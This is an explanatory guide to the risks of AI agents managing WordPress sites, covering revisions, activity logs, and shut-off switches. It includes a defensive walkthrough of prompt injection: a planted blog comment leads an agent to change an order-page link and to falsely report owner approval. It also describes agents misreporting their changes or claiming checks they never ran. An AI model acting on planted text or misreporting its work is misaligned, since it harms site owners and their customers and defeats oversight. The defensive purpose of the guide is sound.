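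A site can also lose old revisions. WordPress keeps every revision unless the site sets a limit. Wake Forest University set a limit of fifteen per page in December 2023 because unlimited revisions were cluttering its database. Once a page reaches the limit, each new save deletes the oldest revision. An agent that corrects a page one section at a time could save it fifteen times in an afternoon, which might delete the last version a person had checked.

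The table below shows how these rules apply to each kind of content. It follows WordPress.com's March 2026 reference, except for menus, where it follows WordPress VIP's list from July.

| Content | Create | Update | Trash | Permanent deletion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Posts and pages | Draft, unless the agent asks for another status | Live at once if published; revisions keep the old title, text and excerpt | Yes, for 30 days; returns as a draft by default | Not offered |
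| Comments | Public if approved | Live at once if approved; old wording lost | Yes, for 30 days | Not offered |
| Media | Not offered | New alt text and captions live at once; old ones lost | Promised for 30 days, but doubtful | Possible in practice |
| Categories and tags | Exist at once | New web address takes effect at once; old values lost | No | Yes, after a second confirmation |
| Classic menus | New menus and entries | Changed entries visible to all visitors at once | No | Yes |

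A lost menu is usually easy to replace, because most menus have only a few entries and an owner with a screenshot can rebuild one in minutes. A mistaken edit to a comment can be more awkward, because the agent may have changed a customer's words under the customer's name, and WordPress no longer has the original.

### Harm that restoring a page doesn't undo

WordPress can restore only its own copy of a page. Publishing sends out other copies, some of them within minutes.

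On WordPress.com, the call that creates a post can include settings for the newsletter and for sharing on social media. A single approved call might therefore put a post online, email it to subscribers and announce it on the bakery's social accounts. If the owner then turns the post back into a draft, the page disappears, but the emails stay in subscribers' inboxes. The owner can delete the social posts, but not any screenshots people have taken of them. Feed readers, which collect new posts from many websites, may keep the first version they fetched. Search engines can show the wrong text until they next visit the page, and a web archive may keep it permanently.

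People's actions after reading a wrong page can matter more than the copies of it. If an agent wrongly removes an allergy warning, a customer may buy the cake and eat it before anyone notices. Restoring the page does not help that customer and may even mislead them, because if they go back to check, they will find the correct text and assume they misread it the first time. After a serious error, the owner should say publicly what was wrong and for how long, and send the correction to everyone who received the original by email.

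Owners who let an agent publish would do well to handle the newsletter and social sharing themselves, so they can check the live page before sending it to anyone. A mistake that has been live for five minutes on a small site has probably had few readers, but an email reaches every subscriber at once.

### A wrong price on sixty pages

Suppose the bakery has a page for each of 60 celebration cakes, and each page gives the £6 delivery charge in its text. On Monday the owner tells the agent to "put delivery up 1.50", meaning to £7.50, and approves an update to all 60 pages. The agent sets the charge to £1.50 instead. The owner finds out on Thursday, after 40 customers have ordered by email.

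Revisions can bring back the old text, but the owner has to open 60 pages and pick the right version of each, which takes an hour at a minute a page. Restoring the old text also brings back the £6 charge, which was already wrong. If a colleague has improved nine of the pages since Monday, those improvements are lost too. For this mistake, it would be quicker to have the agent change the delivery charge again, to £7.50. The owner should check that it changes only the delivery charge, since a packet of candles on the same page might really cost £1.50. Revisions would be much more useful if the agent had garbled each page in a different way.

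If the agent had used drafts, it would have put its changes in 60 copies and left the live pages alone. The owner would have opened one, seen the wrong charge of £1.50 and discarded all 60. But if the agent had got the charge right, someone would have had to move 60 texts onto the live pages by hand, which could have taken longer than changing the charge without an agent.

A staging copy is a private copy of the whole site. The agent could change all 60 pages there, and the owner could look at a few of them before replacing the live pages. The owner can easily discard a bad attempt, but moving changes to the live site needs care because overwriting the live database can erase comments and orders that arrived after the copy was made.

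A full backup contains the site's database and files as they were when the backup was made. It can recover things that revisions don't cover, such as custom fields, deleted categories and image files. But restoring Sunday night's backup on Thursday to correct one number would also remove every comment, post and online order added since the backup. Some backup services can restore only selected parts of a site.

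| Method | Do visitors see £1.50? | How the owner undoes it | Main drawback |
|---|---|---|---|
| Drafts | No | Trash 60 drafts | Correct changes need moving to the live pages by hand |
| Revisions | Yes, until the owner restores each page | Restore 60 pages | Later edits disappear, and some fields don't come back |
| Staging copy | No | Discard the copy | Overwriting the live site can erase new comments and orders |
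| Full backup | Yes, until the restore finishes | Restore the site once | Everything added since the backup disappears |

A staging copy is the best choice for this job if the owner's host provides one. Otherwise, the owner should take a backup just before the agent starts, so that it at least contains the latest comments and orders. None of the four methods helps with the 40 orders once customers have placed them. The bakery must either honour the wrong charge, which costs £6 per order, or £240 in all, or email the 40 customers about the mistake.

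Keeping the delivery charge in one place would be better still. WordPress allows this with synced patterns, which are pieces of content that appear on many pages and change everywhere when somebody edits them. An agent's mistake in a synced pattern would still reach all 60 pages at once, but the owner could correct it with a single edit.

### When nobody reads the drafts

Drafts prevent more harm than the other methods because visitors never see the mistake. They work only if somebody reads them, and an agent can write them much faster than a person can check them. An owner who asks for three posts a week but reads only one of them will have more than a hundred unread drafts after a year.

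Some of these drafts will be out of date. A draft announcing new opening hours from Monday is useless by Wednesday, and an owner who publishes it a month later without checking the date may confuse customers. A full queue also makes it harder to find the drafts that matter, such as a half-finished post the owner was writing themselves.

The other way to deal with a queue is to approve it in bulk. In the WordPress dashboard, a person can select a page of drafts and change their status to "Published" in one step, formally approving posts that nobody has read. An owner who does this every Friday gets little more protection than one who lets the agent publish directly, because the only difference is a few days in which they could notice a problem before the posts go live.

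When a Contributor agent's drafts pile up, owners are also tempted to make the account an Author, which removes the draft-only limit. Asking the agent for fewer drafts would be safer. The owner could tell it to stop when five are waiting, and could delete any draft that nobody has opened within a month. If the owner regularly deletes most of the drafts, the site didn't need those posts.

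## Activity logs: what they record and what they cannot show

When nobody reads an agent's work closely, a mistake can stay on a site for weeks. By the time someone notices it, the owner may not remember asking for the change. The platform's activity log records changes to the site, when they were made, and which account made them. Automattic listed activity logs among the safeguards it announced in March 2026, but a log doesn't prevent mistakes by itself. If an agent moves a bakery's Easter menu to the trash, the log records the change, but visitors still can't find the page.

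Owners can use a log to notice a problem, trace its cause, or work out who was responsible. Noticing a problem requires a person or software to check the log. Tracing a cause requires detail about what changed. WordPress.com gives the example of a site that goes down around 2:30 p.m., where the log shows a plugin update at 2:29. Assigning responsibility requires entries that name the right person and show whether an agent was involved.

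### What WordPress.com records

WordPress.com uses the activity log from Jetpack. According to its guide *View your site's activity*, last reviewed in March 2026, an agent's changes appear under the user's own name with a note such as "via Anthropic/Cowork (MCP)", so the owner can tell an edit made through Claude Cowork from one that somebody typed in the dashboard. The note identifies the application but not the conversation in which someone asked for the change, although webhosting.today described this at launch as "full attribution".

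Jetpack also stores the user's email address and role, the type of activity and the time. When somebody changes a setting, it stores the previous value. It doesn't list a page's earlier text among the data it stores, so an owner who wants the old wording has to look in the page's revisions.

How far back an owner can see depends on the plan:

| Plan | Visible history of changes to posts and pages |
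|---|---|
| WordPress.com Free | Latest 20 events |
| WordPress.com Personal and Premium | 30 days |
| WordPress.com Business and Commerce | No time limit |
| Jetpack Free, on a self-hosted site | Latest 20 events |
| Jetpack Pro | 30 days |
| Jetpack Complete | 1 year |

Jetpack moves older entries into long-term storage, where it keeps them indefinitely but doesn't show them to the site owner. Even on the larger plans, the log screen displays at most 1,000 events at once.

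A limit of 20 events may be enough for someone who edits by hand, but an agent can reach it in minutes. WordPress.com now offers agent access on free plans too. If an agent corrects the bakery's address on 50 pages, the owner of a free site can see only the last 20 of those edits and nothing earlier. An agent that rewrites the descriptions of 500 images would take up half of the 1,000 events the screen can show.

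The log may also leave out some permanent changes, such as deletions of categories and tags, which can't be undone from the trash. The launch announcement that Allen reposted promised that all of the agent's changes would be visible in the log. However, WordPress.com's list of recorded activities doesn't mention categories or tags, and Jetpack's retention table includes their deletion among events that Jetpack stores but doesn't currently show to owners.

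Only Administrators can view the Jetpack log, so an Editor can't use it to check what their own agent did. Jetpack offers no way to export the log, so an owner on a 30-day plan who discovers a serious problem should take screenshots of the relevant entries before they disappear from view.

### Logs made for agents

WordPress VIP's *Secure MCP* (2026) describes a separate log for agents, the MCP Call Log, which records every tool call, attributes it to the user who authorised the agent, and marks it as coming through MCP. One view covers the whole organisation and another covers a single environment, such as the live site. Only people with a specific permission for audit events can read either view.

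The Call Log covers every call, including those that only read something. If an agent leaked the bakery's supplier prices through a draft, a log of changes would show only the draft and its publication, while a log of calls should also show that the agent opened another post shortly beforehand.

WordPress VIP also keeps an older log of changes to a customer's hosting. According to its *Audit Log* (2021), each entry gives the time, the person, a sentence describing the event and the thing it affected. Nobody can alter the entries, and the company keeps them for as long as the organisation remains a customer. When an agent changes something through the hosting tools, WordPress VIP records the change in both logs. It doesn't promise this for edits to a site's content, and it doesn't state how long it keeps Call Log entries.

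It is also unclear how much detail the Call Log records about a content edit. Agents on WordPress VIP carry out every content operation through one tool, `wordpress_execute_ability`, so an entry that gave only the tool's name would not distinguish a punctuation change from trashing a page. An entry needs to include at least the operation and the page, but the documentation doesn't specify whether it does.

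For self-hosted sites, *Agent Abilities for MCP* writes each entry before the call runs, so a call that crashes halfway is still logged. It also records refused calls, which can be informative. If an agent with a Contributor account has tried to publish five times, it has probably misunderstood its job, even though it did no damage.

Each log entry includes the user, the operation and, for connections made through OAuth, the AI application. It also lists the names of the fields in the call but never their contents. Omitting the contents protects private information, such as a customer's address, but also hides some faults. Before version 1.4.2, the plugin had a bug that published a post when the agent asked for a draft, and then reported success. The log would have shown a successful call that included a status field, but not that the agent had set it to "draft".

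The plugin *MCP Logs* stores the full request and response, up to 64 KB each, and groups them by session so that someone can follow an agent's work from start to finish. It removes login credentials before saving, but any private text the agent read or wrote is stored in the site's database. It identifies agents by a session header, a label that most clients send automatically, and records nothing from clients that don't send one.

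### A false sentence found three weeks later

Suppose the bakery's About page says "We bake with organic flour", and the owner asks an agent to make the page sound more confident. The agent changes the sentence to "We have been certified organic since 2019", and the owner approves it. Three weeks later, a customer asks to see the certificate, but the bakery has never had one.

The owner can search the page's revisions for the first version that contains the sentence, note when WordPress saved it, and look up that time in the activity log. On a Personal plan, the entry will be visible for about nine more days. On a free plan, it is probably gone, unless there has been very little other activity on the site since.

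The bakery uses WordPress.com, but the other logs would answer a different set of questions about the same edit:

| Question | WordPress.com activity log | WordPress VIP Call Log | *Agent Abilities for MCP* | *MCP Logs* |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Which account made the edit? | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Which agent was it? | The application | Only that it used MCP | The application, if connected through OAuth | The session, and perhaps the application |
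| What did the agent send? | Only the kind of change | Not documented | Field names only | Yes, up to 64 KB |
| What text did it replace? | No | Not documented | No | Only if the agent read the page first |
| What had the owner asked for? | No | No | No | No |
| What did the owner see when approving? | No | No | No | No |

The last two answers matter most for preventing a repeat, and they are in the owner's conversation with the agent. If the agent only said "I'll tighten the wording", the owner never saw the false claim, and a preview of the page would have helped. If the agent showed the whole new text, the owner overlooked the claim, and another preview might not have helped. The owner couldn't tell which had happened even from a complete copy of the call, because `user_confirmed` would be true either way.

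### Shared accounts and lost conversations

The account name in the log is less useful when several people share the account. If the bakery's owner and an assistant both sign in as "bakery" and both use Claude, the entry for the About page could refer to either of them. WordPress VIP tells users not to share access tokens because a token carries the identity of the person who authorised it.

Giving the agent its own account makes its changes easy to find. But if everyone on a team uses that one account, the log doesn't show which person gave the instruction. A larger team could create a separate agent account for each person. A two-person bakery doesn't need the extra administration, as long as the owner and the assistant each use their own login.

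The conversation may be harder to recover than the log entry, because it is kept in the AI application and the person who had it may have deleted it or left the company. Chi argues in *What a Real MCP Audit Trail for Tool Calls Looks Like* that nobody can reconstruct an incident from the tool's name, the time and the user ID once the client has discarded the rest. Chi was writing for a software vendor's blog, but the same problem arises with the About page.

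Moveworks' *View MCP Tool Call Logs* explains how an administrator can enter a conversation's ID, find the tool calls that came from it, and inspect what the assistant sent and what the tools returned. Moveworks can offer this because it runs both the assistant and the log. WordPress.com has no such view of a conversation in Claude or ChatGPT, so the owner would be sensible to save the request and the agent's proposal elsewhere before a large job.

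### Asking the agent what it changed

The March announcement suggested that owners could "just ask your AI agent" for a list of its changes. This can quickly remind owners what was changed, but it is a poor way to find mistakes. If an agent replaces "organic flour" with "certified organic" because it thinks the new phrase means the same thing and sounds livelier, it will report that it improved the wording.

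An agent can also misinform the owner because a tool gave it false information. With the draft bug in *Agent Abilities for MCP*, an agent that accurately repeated the plugin's reply would have said that the post was a draft when visitors could already read it.

Some platforms let the agent fetch log entries, which are more reliable than its memory. WordPress VIP offers this for its Audit Log, and *Agent Abilities for MCP* offers it for its own log. The owner still gets the agent's summary of the entries, so they should check the log directly when the answer matters.

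A fixed format makes an agent's report easier to check. At Wbcom Designs, Dubey has every publishing agent list what it did, the IDs and addresses of the posts, the checks it ran, and any failures. A person can then scan five reports in a few minutes and spot an empty field. An agent could still list a check it never ran, so Dubey's claim that an agent can't quietly skip a check and still hand in a tidy report seems too optimistic. The addresses are the most useful part because the owner can click on them and look at the posts.

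### Alerts and checks of the live site

Reading the log regularly would help owners notice unexpected deletions or new users. It would do little to help them catch a false sentence, because the entry for an edited page doesn't include the new text. Few owners will keep checking the log, especially if most entries are routine.

Alerts can bring unusual entries to the owner's attention. *MCP Logs* has three alert rules, all off by default. They detect sessions that send too many requests, calls to tools on a list of destructive operations, and runs of errors. When a rule is triggered, the plugin can email the owner and, if the owner has chosen this, shut off agent access.

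The rules run after each request, so the first deletion may already have happened when the email arrives, but they could still stop later ones. With a limit of twenty requests in ten minutes, for example, an agent putting the wrong address on fifty pages would lose access before it finished.

None of the three rules would have caught the agent's change to the About page, which was a single ordinary edit made without an error. The owner could get an alert for every edit to a published page, but if an agent does daily upkeep on the site, those emails would soon go unread. Narrower alerts are more practical. The paid version of *Simple History*, a general logging plugin, can filter alerts by user and event type, and send them by email or to chat services such as Slack. An owner whose agent has its own account could choose to be alerted only when that account deletes something or changes a user.

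*Simple History* can also send copies of its entries to storage outside the site. This is useful because an Administrator can clear the logs that the other two plugins keep in the site's database. *Agent Abilities for MCP* at least leaves a marker when somebody clears its log, and agents can't delete entries from *MCP Logs* unless the owner changes the plugin's code.

Catching wrong text requires checking the page itself. A simple program could fetch the bakery's most important pages every night, compare them with the previous night's copies, and email the owner any sentences that had changed. The owner would have seen "certified organic since 2019" the next morning instead of three weeks later. The program would also detect a draft published by mistake. It should run separately from the agent, so that a misunderstanding by the agent can't affect the check.

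Such a check is most useful to owners who let the agent act without asking, because they may first learn of a change from the email.

### Cutting off the agent

When someone notices a problem, they need a quick way to stop the agent from making it worse. On WordPress VIP, an organisation's administrator can select "Deactivate MCP" to stop every agent from reaching any of the organisation's sites through MCP. If the problem affects only one site, that site's administrator can switch off both sets of tools there without stopping the other teams' agents.

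When the organisation's administrator turns MCP back on, WordPress VIP restores each site's earlier settings. This makes the switch easier to use in a hurry, because after a false alarm the teams lose some time but don't have to set everything up again. Turning MCP off doesn't undo anything the agent has already done. An organisation should make sure someone who can use the switch is available whenever its agents are running.

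The *MCP Logs* plugin gives owners of self-hosted sites a similar switch. Its alert emails contain a link that turns off agent access, and the plugin keeps recording the requests it blocks, so the owner can see whether the agent is still sending them. But the plugin recognises agents by their session header, so a client that doesn't send one may get past the switch.

*Agent Abilities for MCP* has a less drastic option, a read-only mode that removes the agent's access to every tool that can change the site. The agent can still help find the affected pages.

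An owner who needs to stop an agent quickly should first revoke its connection or delete its application password, and keep that plugin installed until they have read the log. Uninstalling the plugin deletes the log but leaves the agent's WordPress account and any application password in place. That password works for the whole site, so the agent could still get in by another route.

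## Hidden instructions and stolen access

An agent's mistake or an owner's inattention can cause unwanted changes to a site. An outsider can also cause them by misleading the agent or getting hold of its access. For example, a forgotten application password works for anyone who finds it.

Prompt injection occurs when an agent wrongly treats text it reads as instructions. Publishing sites are particularly at risk because anyone can leave a comment or fill in a contact form, and guest authors send in whole posts. Sorting through this material is dull, so owners like to hand it to an agent. An agent that tidies comments is therefore reading strangers' text while able to edit the site.

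WordPress.com has added a less obvious source of text that could carry hidden instructions. One of the tools that Scalekit reproduced is for chatting with a public blog whose owner has opted in. It returns passages from the blog along with the blogger's guidelines, and the model is supposed to answer in the blogger's voice. The model has to follow a stranger's guidance on tone but ignore any other requests from the stranger. WordPress.com tells the model not to use this tool while managing a site, but only the model enforces that rule.

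An add-on for Drupal, another CMS, had a flaw of this kind. The add-on, which analyses how well pages will do in search results, sent a page's text, including its comments, to a language model and saved the answer as a report for staff. According to Drupal (2026), planted text could lead the model to put code in the report that would run in the browser of anyone who opened it, though this doesn't work on every attempt. The model had no tools for editing the site, but the add-on displayed its output without filtering it. Version 1.1.3 fixed this in July.

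### From a comment to a changed page

The bakery takes wholesale orders through a page that links to an order form. A stranger comments on an old recipe post, praising the rye loaf and then adding a paragraph meant for AI agents. The paragraph poses as a note from the bakery and asks for a different link on the order page. The attack could then go like this:

1. WordPress holds the comment for moderation, so visitors can't see it.
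2. The owner asks the agent to clear the spam out of the queue.
3. The agent fetches the waiting comments, and the model reads the planted paragraph.
4. The model takes the paragraph as part of its job and looks up the order page.
5. It writes a call that changes the link, with `user_confirmed` set to true.
6. WordPress.com checks the account's role and switches, then saves the page.

Wholesale customers now send their orders to the stranger. Moderation normally keeps unwanted text away from readers, but here it put the text in the queue the agent was about to read.

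| Safeguard | When it could stop the edit | When it doesn't help |
|---|---|---|
| Permission | The owner has switched off page editing for the agent's account | The owner used "Enable all" |
| Approval that the agent reports | The model still asks, and the owner wonders why a page has come up | The model takes the planted note as consent |
| Approval prompt in the AI application | The owner notices that the call would change a page | The owner once clicked "always allow" for that tool |
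| Drafts | The planted text asks for a new post, and the agent saves it as a draft | The edit is to a live page |
| Activity log | Never, but it shows the page edit afterwards | Nobody looks |

Only the safeguard in the first row works without anyone paying attention. It still needs the switches, because any standard role that can moderate comments can also change every page.

An owner who chooses "Always allow" can easily turn off more prompts than intended. With the combined content tool that WordPress.com offered in September, an owner who got tired of confirming spam deletions could have turned off the prompt for the order page too.

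If planted text led the agent to invite a stranger as an Administrator, the result would be worse than a changed link, because the stranger would still have access after the owner repaired the page.

### Why a model can take text for an instruction

Most programs keep commands and data apart. A search-and-replace tool, for example, doesn't execute the text it replaces. A language model instead receives the owner's request, the tool descriptions and the comments as one sequence of text, and generates its output from all of it. Developers mark the source of each part and train the model to prioritize the owner's words over text that a tool returns. But the model learns this priority from examples, and no separate mechanism guarantees that it will hold for a comment unlike any in training.

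The agent can't ignore every request it finds in a comment. If a customer writes that the Saturday hours on the site are wrong, the owner may well want the agent to look into it. An attacker can ask for a change to a page in the same polite tone. The difference is whether the writer has any authority over the site, and the agent can't determine that from the wording.

Owners sometimes tell an agent to follow instructions in the content it reads. Wang and colleagues give the example of a user who tells an agent to read a file and follow its instructions, which authorises whatever the file contains. On a website, "Deal with the requests in the comments" would likewise authorise whatever commenters ask for.

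The most effective attacks no longer look like crude commands, so they are hard to recognise. Penligent reports that OpenAI, in guidance from March 2026, compared them to social engineering, the methods that confidence tricksters use on people. A filter that looks for suspicious phrases would miss an attack written as a believable note about an outdated link.

A second model could check the agent's actions, and recent tests suggest that this helps a good deal. Wang and colleagues object that this is circular, since text that misleads the agent may also mislead the second model. Their objection is a good reason not to rely on this check alone.

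### How often planted text works

Researchers built early benchmarks for this problem in 2024, such as InjecAgent and AgentDojo. Models have changed so much since then that the early results don't describe current agents.

Anthropic published newer figures in July 2026 in the system card for Claude Opus 5, the report on the model's safety tests. One test, from the security company Gray Swan, consisted of 1,130 attacks in 28 scenarios in which agents wrote code, used tools or operated a screen, according to The Space Lab's *Claude Opus 5 Just Crushed AI Prompt Injection Attacks* (2026). A second test used agents that browse the web. The Decoder's *Opus 5 may have solved browser-based prompt injection* gives results with and without auto mode, which scans incoming text for planted instructions and separately blocks dangerous actions.

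*GPT-6 Sol Scores 97.13% on Indirect Injection Defense* (Cross, 2026) reports OpenAI's October figures for its models. GPT-6 Sol resisted 99.99% of direct attempts to override its instructions but 97.13% of indirect ones, which arrive in outside content, as the bakery's comment did. Gray Swan's public tracker has the newest independent results, from around the start of December, which UA.News summarises in *OpenAI and Anthropic models bypass evaluation systems less often*.

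| Model | Setting | Attacks that succeeded |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | Gray Swan's 28 scenarios, one attempt | 0.2% |
| Claude Opus 5 | The same, 15 attempts | 2.0% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | The same, 15 attempts | 20.0% |
| Claude Opus 5 | Web browsing, no added safeguards | 3.7% |
| Claude Opus 5 | Web browsing in 129 scenarios, with auto mode | 0% |
| GPT-6 Sol | OpenAI's own figure for indirect injection | 2.9% |
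| Gemini 4 Argon | Gray Swan's tracker, 15 attacks | 2.3% |
| Nemotron 3.5 Super VL | Gray Swan's tracker, 15 attacks | 94.3% |

The two OpenAI figures come from different tests, so they don't show how much GPT-6 improved on GPT-5.6. In September, Anthropic called Claude Mythos 5.1 its most robust model on an outside benchmark for indirect injection. Claude models came close behind Gemini in the December tracker.

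The zero in the table is encouraging, but it doesn't prove that attacks on browsing agents always fail. If one scenario in a hundred had a weakness, a test of 129 scenarios would still have about a 27% chance of finding none (0.99^129 ≈ 0.27). The attackers in the test also hadn't had months to study the new safeguards.

Repeated attempts matter because an attacker can easily post many comments. The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals* reports that strong attacks on an older model from November 2025 worked 4.7% of the time on one attempt, 33.6% within ten and 63% within a hundred. If every attempt had an independent 4.7% chance of success, a hundred attempts would include at least one success about 99% of the time (1 − 0.953^100). The lower measured rate suggests that attacks failed in some situations however often they were repeated, and succeeded fairly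 easily in others.

PromptArmor, which sells AI security services, tests agents on longer office tasks, such as analysing a bond portfolio and recommending a trading strategy. Its *FrontierBreach* reports that the company's attacks succeed against leading models from every provider. It also calls the benchmark the only one known to have broken Gemini 4 Carbon, which conflicts with the 2.5% that Gray Swan measured for that model. Long tasks are still worth testing because they give an agent more outside text to read.

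None of these tests used a queue of blog comments. The attackers were also trying hard to succeed, so the rates are much higher than the share of ordinary comments that would mislead an agent. But a spammer can send the same comments to thousands of sites. If the 2% rate for 15 attempts also applied to blog comments, a spammer who targeted 5,000 sites that use agents would get through on about 100.

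Choosing a resistant model is the easiest way for owners to protect their sites, given how widely models vary, from 2.3% to 94.3%. WordPress.com can't make that choice for them because it lets people connect many different AI applications. An owner who picks a cheap open model to sort comments because the job is easy may be giving the riskiest reading on the site to the model most easily misled by planted text.

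### What a misled agent's word is worth

Agent-reported approval can catch an agent's own misunderstandings, but it gives very little protection against a successful prompt injection, because the model that fills in `user_confirmed` is the one the attacker has misled. If the attacker writes in the planted note that the owner has already agreed, the model may accept this and report an approval that nobody gave.

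Genuine approval from the owner can also be worthless. The agent might finish dealing with the spam and then ask, "Shall I also fix the outdated link on the order page?" It would be repeating in good faith what it read in the comment, and the owner would probably trust the suggestion because it came from their own assistant. Hossain and colleagues cite 2026 research that found people rarely notice when someone uses a compromised agent to deceive them.

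Confirmation is more reliable when it is handled outside the agent, because the stranger's text can't influence the code that requests it. An AI application can build the confirmation prompt from the call itself, so the owner sees `pages.update` and the new link even if the agent describes the change as housekeeping. Step-up verification doesn't rely on the agent's description either. In both cases, the request should show the change but leave out the agent's reasons for it, which may come directly from the comment.

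This also fails if the person approves without reading. If earlier prompts have worn the owner down, an outside prompt is hardly better than the agent's own question.

Even so, agent-reported approval fails more often, because misleading the model can be enough. If the approval prompt appears outside the agent, the attacker also needs the owner to be inattentive, and a request to change a page looks odd in the middle of a job about comments. But an owner who has just confirmed sixty spam deletions one by one is probably much less likely to notice it.

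Blocking an action automatically doesn't depend on a reviewer's attention. In a test without human reviewers, Hossain and colleagues set their monitoring software to block any action that broke the user's stated limits or that the software couldn't evaluate. For one agent, harmful effects fell from 43.3% to 5.0%, and the agent completed slightly fewer legitimate tasks. The test used office work and limits written in advance. The bakery can easily write its own limit, which is that a job about comments must never change a page.

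### Leaked tokens and broad access

An outsider who has the agent's token doesn't need to mislead the agent, because the site treats them as the person who authorised the agent. Tokens can leak through a shared settings file, a posted screenshot or a stolen laptop.

Approval in the conversation doesn't stop someone who has stolen access. The thief's program can set `user_confirmed` to true, and the owner never sees a prompt because the call doesn't pass through the owner's AI application. The log doesn't help much, since it records the changes as the owner's. Permissions still limit what the thief can do, and step-up verification should still stop the sensitive actions it covers, as long as the thief can't also sign in as the owner.

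The damage a thief can do depends on how much access the owner granted at sign-in. On WordPress.com, an agent can look up every site available to the person who connected it, including self-hosted sites that use Jetpack. A freelancer who manages twenty clients' sites and wants help with only one blog can put all twenty at risk with a single sign-in.

Some plugins grant even more access. AI Engine, which adds chatbots and an MCP server to self-hosted WordPress sites, let owners set a fixed token for their agent. Wordfence's *100,000 WordPress Sites Affected by Privilege Escalation via MCP in AI Engine* (2025) examined code that gave administrator access to any program presenting this token in the usual way. Anyone who found the token could have taken over the site, even if the owner only wanted the agent to write a few drafts.

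### Flaws in plugins that expose MCP tools

That advisory was mainly about a different mistake. Wordfence, which makes security software for WordPress, found that AI Engine checked a token if a request contained one, but let any logged-in user through without one. On a shop or membership site, a stranger can often log in by signing up for a free account. They could then use the agent's tools to edit and delete posts or make themselves an administrator.

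A few months later, AI Engine exposed the token itself. One of its settings put the token in a web address for AI applications that couldn't send it any other way, and the site then listed that address in a public index. Wordfence's *100,000 WordPress Sites Affected by Privilege Escalation Vulnerability in AI Engine* (2025) explains that owners who had used the setting had to install the fix and also replace the token, since someone might already have copied it.

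The "100,000 sites" in both titles is the number of active installations. The critical risk applied only to sites whose owners had turned on the MCP feature, in the first case, or the setting that puts the token in the address, in the second. Both were off by default, so fewer sites, probably far fewer, were exposed to it.

More flaws followed in 2026, in AI Engine and in other plugins:

| Plugin and date | Who could misuse it | What they could reach | Fix |
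|---|---|---|---|
| AI Engine, June 2025 | Any logged-in user | Posts, comments, users and settings | Version 2.8.4 |
| AI Engine, November 2025 | Anyone | The agent's token, and full control with it | Version 3.1.4 and a new token |
| AI Engine, May 2026 | Any logged-in user | Tools meant for administrators | Version 3.5.0 |
| Royal MCP, June 2026 | Any logged-in user | Private content, and other people's posts | Version 1.4.26 |
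| MountDev AI MCP Connector, July 2026 | Anyone | A token with an administrator's access | Version 1.6.2 |
| AI Engine, August 2026 | Any Editor | Stored keys and tokens | Version 3.6.4 |

Several of these arose because a plugin checked that a token was genuine but not that its user had the right to take the requested action. AI Engine's developer introduced this flaw with a new sign-in system in version 3.4.9, as ZeroPath explains. Wordfence's *AI Engine 3.4.9* (2026) rates the flaw's severity 8.8 out of 10. Royal MCP's developers left the permission check out of most of their tools, according to WPScan's *Royal MCP &lt; 1.4.26* (2026).

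MCP sign-in allows an AI application that is new to a site to register itself, which saves the owner some setup. This is safe if an administrator then has to approve the connection. Wordfence (2026) found that MountDev's plugin skipped that approval, so a stranger could register a program and obtain an administrator's token without the owner doing anything.

Giving an agent a lesser role also works only if the plugin keeps the roles apart. INCIBE's *CVE-2026-16954* (2026) describes how AI Engine put its secret keys into the code of a page that Editors could open. An owner who gave a colleague the Editor role had unknowingly given them the site's authentication tokens too. INCIBE's *CVE-2026-15988* (2026) describes another AI Engine flaw, in versions up to 3.6.5, that let an outsider create administrator accounts if an administrator clicked on a prepared link.

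Wordfence listed ten more flaws in AI Engine between 23 September and 30 October 2026. Eight scored 5.3 or lower for severity. One of the two serious ones again involved applications that register themselves. The other let someone without an account plant hidden instructions in the site's error log, where the plugin's AI advisor would read them.

This list is long partly because the plugin is popular and people examine it closely. Wordfence paid $2,145 for the report on the exposed token, which it received one day after the flaw was introduced. A plugin with ten users may have no known flaws only because nobody has checked it. Owners of self-hosted sites should turn on automatic updates for any plugin that exposes MCP tools, and remove the plugin if they no longer use an agent.

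### Keeping reading and writing apart

Unlike a flaw in a plugin, a model's vulnerability to planted text cannot be fully fixed by an update. OpenAI's March guidance therefore recommends designing a system so that an attack does little harm even when it succeeds. For a website, the most thorough way to do this is to prevent an agent from both reading strangers' text and editing the site in the same session.

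The bakery could handle its comments in two sessions. The first can read the queue but can't change anything, and it produces a list of comment numbers, each marked "spam" or "keep". The second can change the site but sees only that list. If planted text misleads the first session, the worst it can do to the site is get the wrong comments approved or deleted.

This works only if the list contains nothing but numbers and the two permitted words. If the first session writes a summary in its own words, the owner may paste the planted request into the second session along with the summary. A small program that rejects anything else in the list would prevent this, but most owners would need help to set one up.

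Using two sessions prevents the agent from doing jobs that need both abilities at once. It can't answer a customer's question about pricing, because it would have to both read the question and reply to it. It can't correct the Saturday hours when a customer points out a mistake, unless the owner passes on the correction. This limitation matters little for handling spam, but it removes most of the reason for having an agent if the owner wants thoughtful replies in a busy comment section.

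### Fewer tools while reading

A less strict method is to use one session but take away the tools it doesn't need. On WordPress.com, the owner could create a second Editor account for the agent and turn on only the comment operations. The agent could then read a planted note about the order page but couldn't act on it. The owner has to maintain two connections and remember which to use for each job. This seems the best compromise of the three defences for most small sites.

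Replies to comments deserve some caution even then. They are public, and an Editor's account can read private posts, so planted text might lead the agent to include the bakery's supplier prices in a reply. Cross describes a similar flaw, EchoLeak, found in Microsoft 365 Copilot in 2025, through which planted text could extract data without the user clicking on anything. An owner who lets the agent work unattended should leave replies switched off, or keep private material where the agent's account can't read it.

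### Credentials that expire

Short-lived credentials limit how long a stolen token is useful. WordPress VIP's access tokens last two weeks, which gives a thief plenty of time to use one, whereas a token that lasted an hour might expire before a thief found it. Application passwords on self-hosted sites are worse in this respect because they work until somebody revokes them.

Token expiry doesn't protect against prompt injection, since a misled agent uses its own valid token. It also wouldn't have protected MountDev's users, because a stranger could have collected a new token whenever the old one expired. Frequent expiry interrupts long jobs unless the application can renew its token automatically, and then an attacker can steal the renewal token instead.

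An owner who needs an agent only once a month can get most of the benefit by disconnecting it after each job, but will have to sign in again the next time.

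## Errors and volume when content is published without close review

Even when nobody tampers with an agent, it may invent a source or misstate a price, and the owner may publish the text without checking it. Close review means checking that the facts are right, that the sources exist, and that the text is fair to the people it names.

Approving a post for publication is much quicker than checking its content. If a bakery's agent writes a post on the history of sourdough, the owner can see in a few seconds that it has the right title and is going on the right site. Finding out whether the historian it quotes ever said those words might take twenty minutes. WordPress.com's approvals cover the act of publishing, and an owner can give every approval without reading the post.

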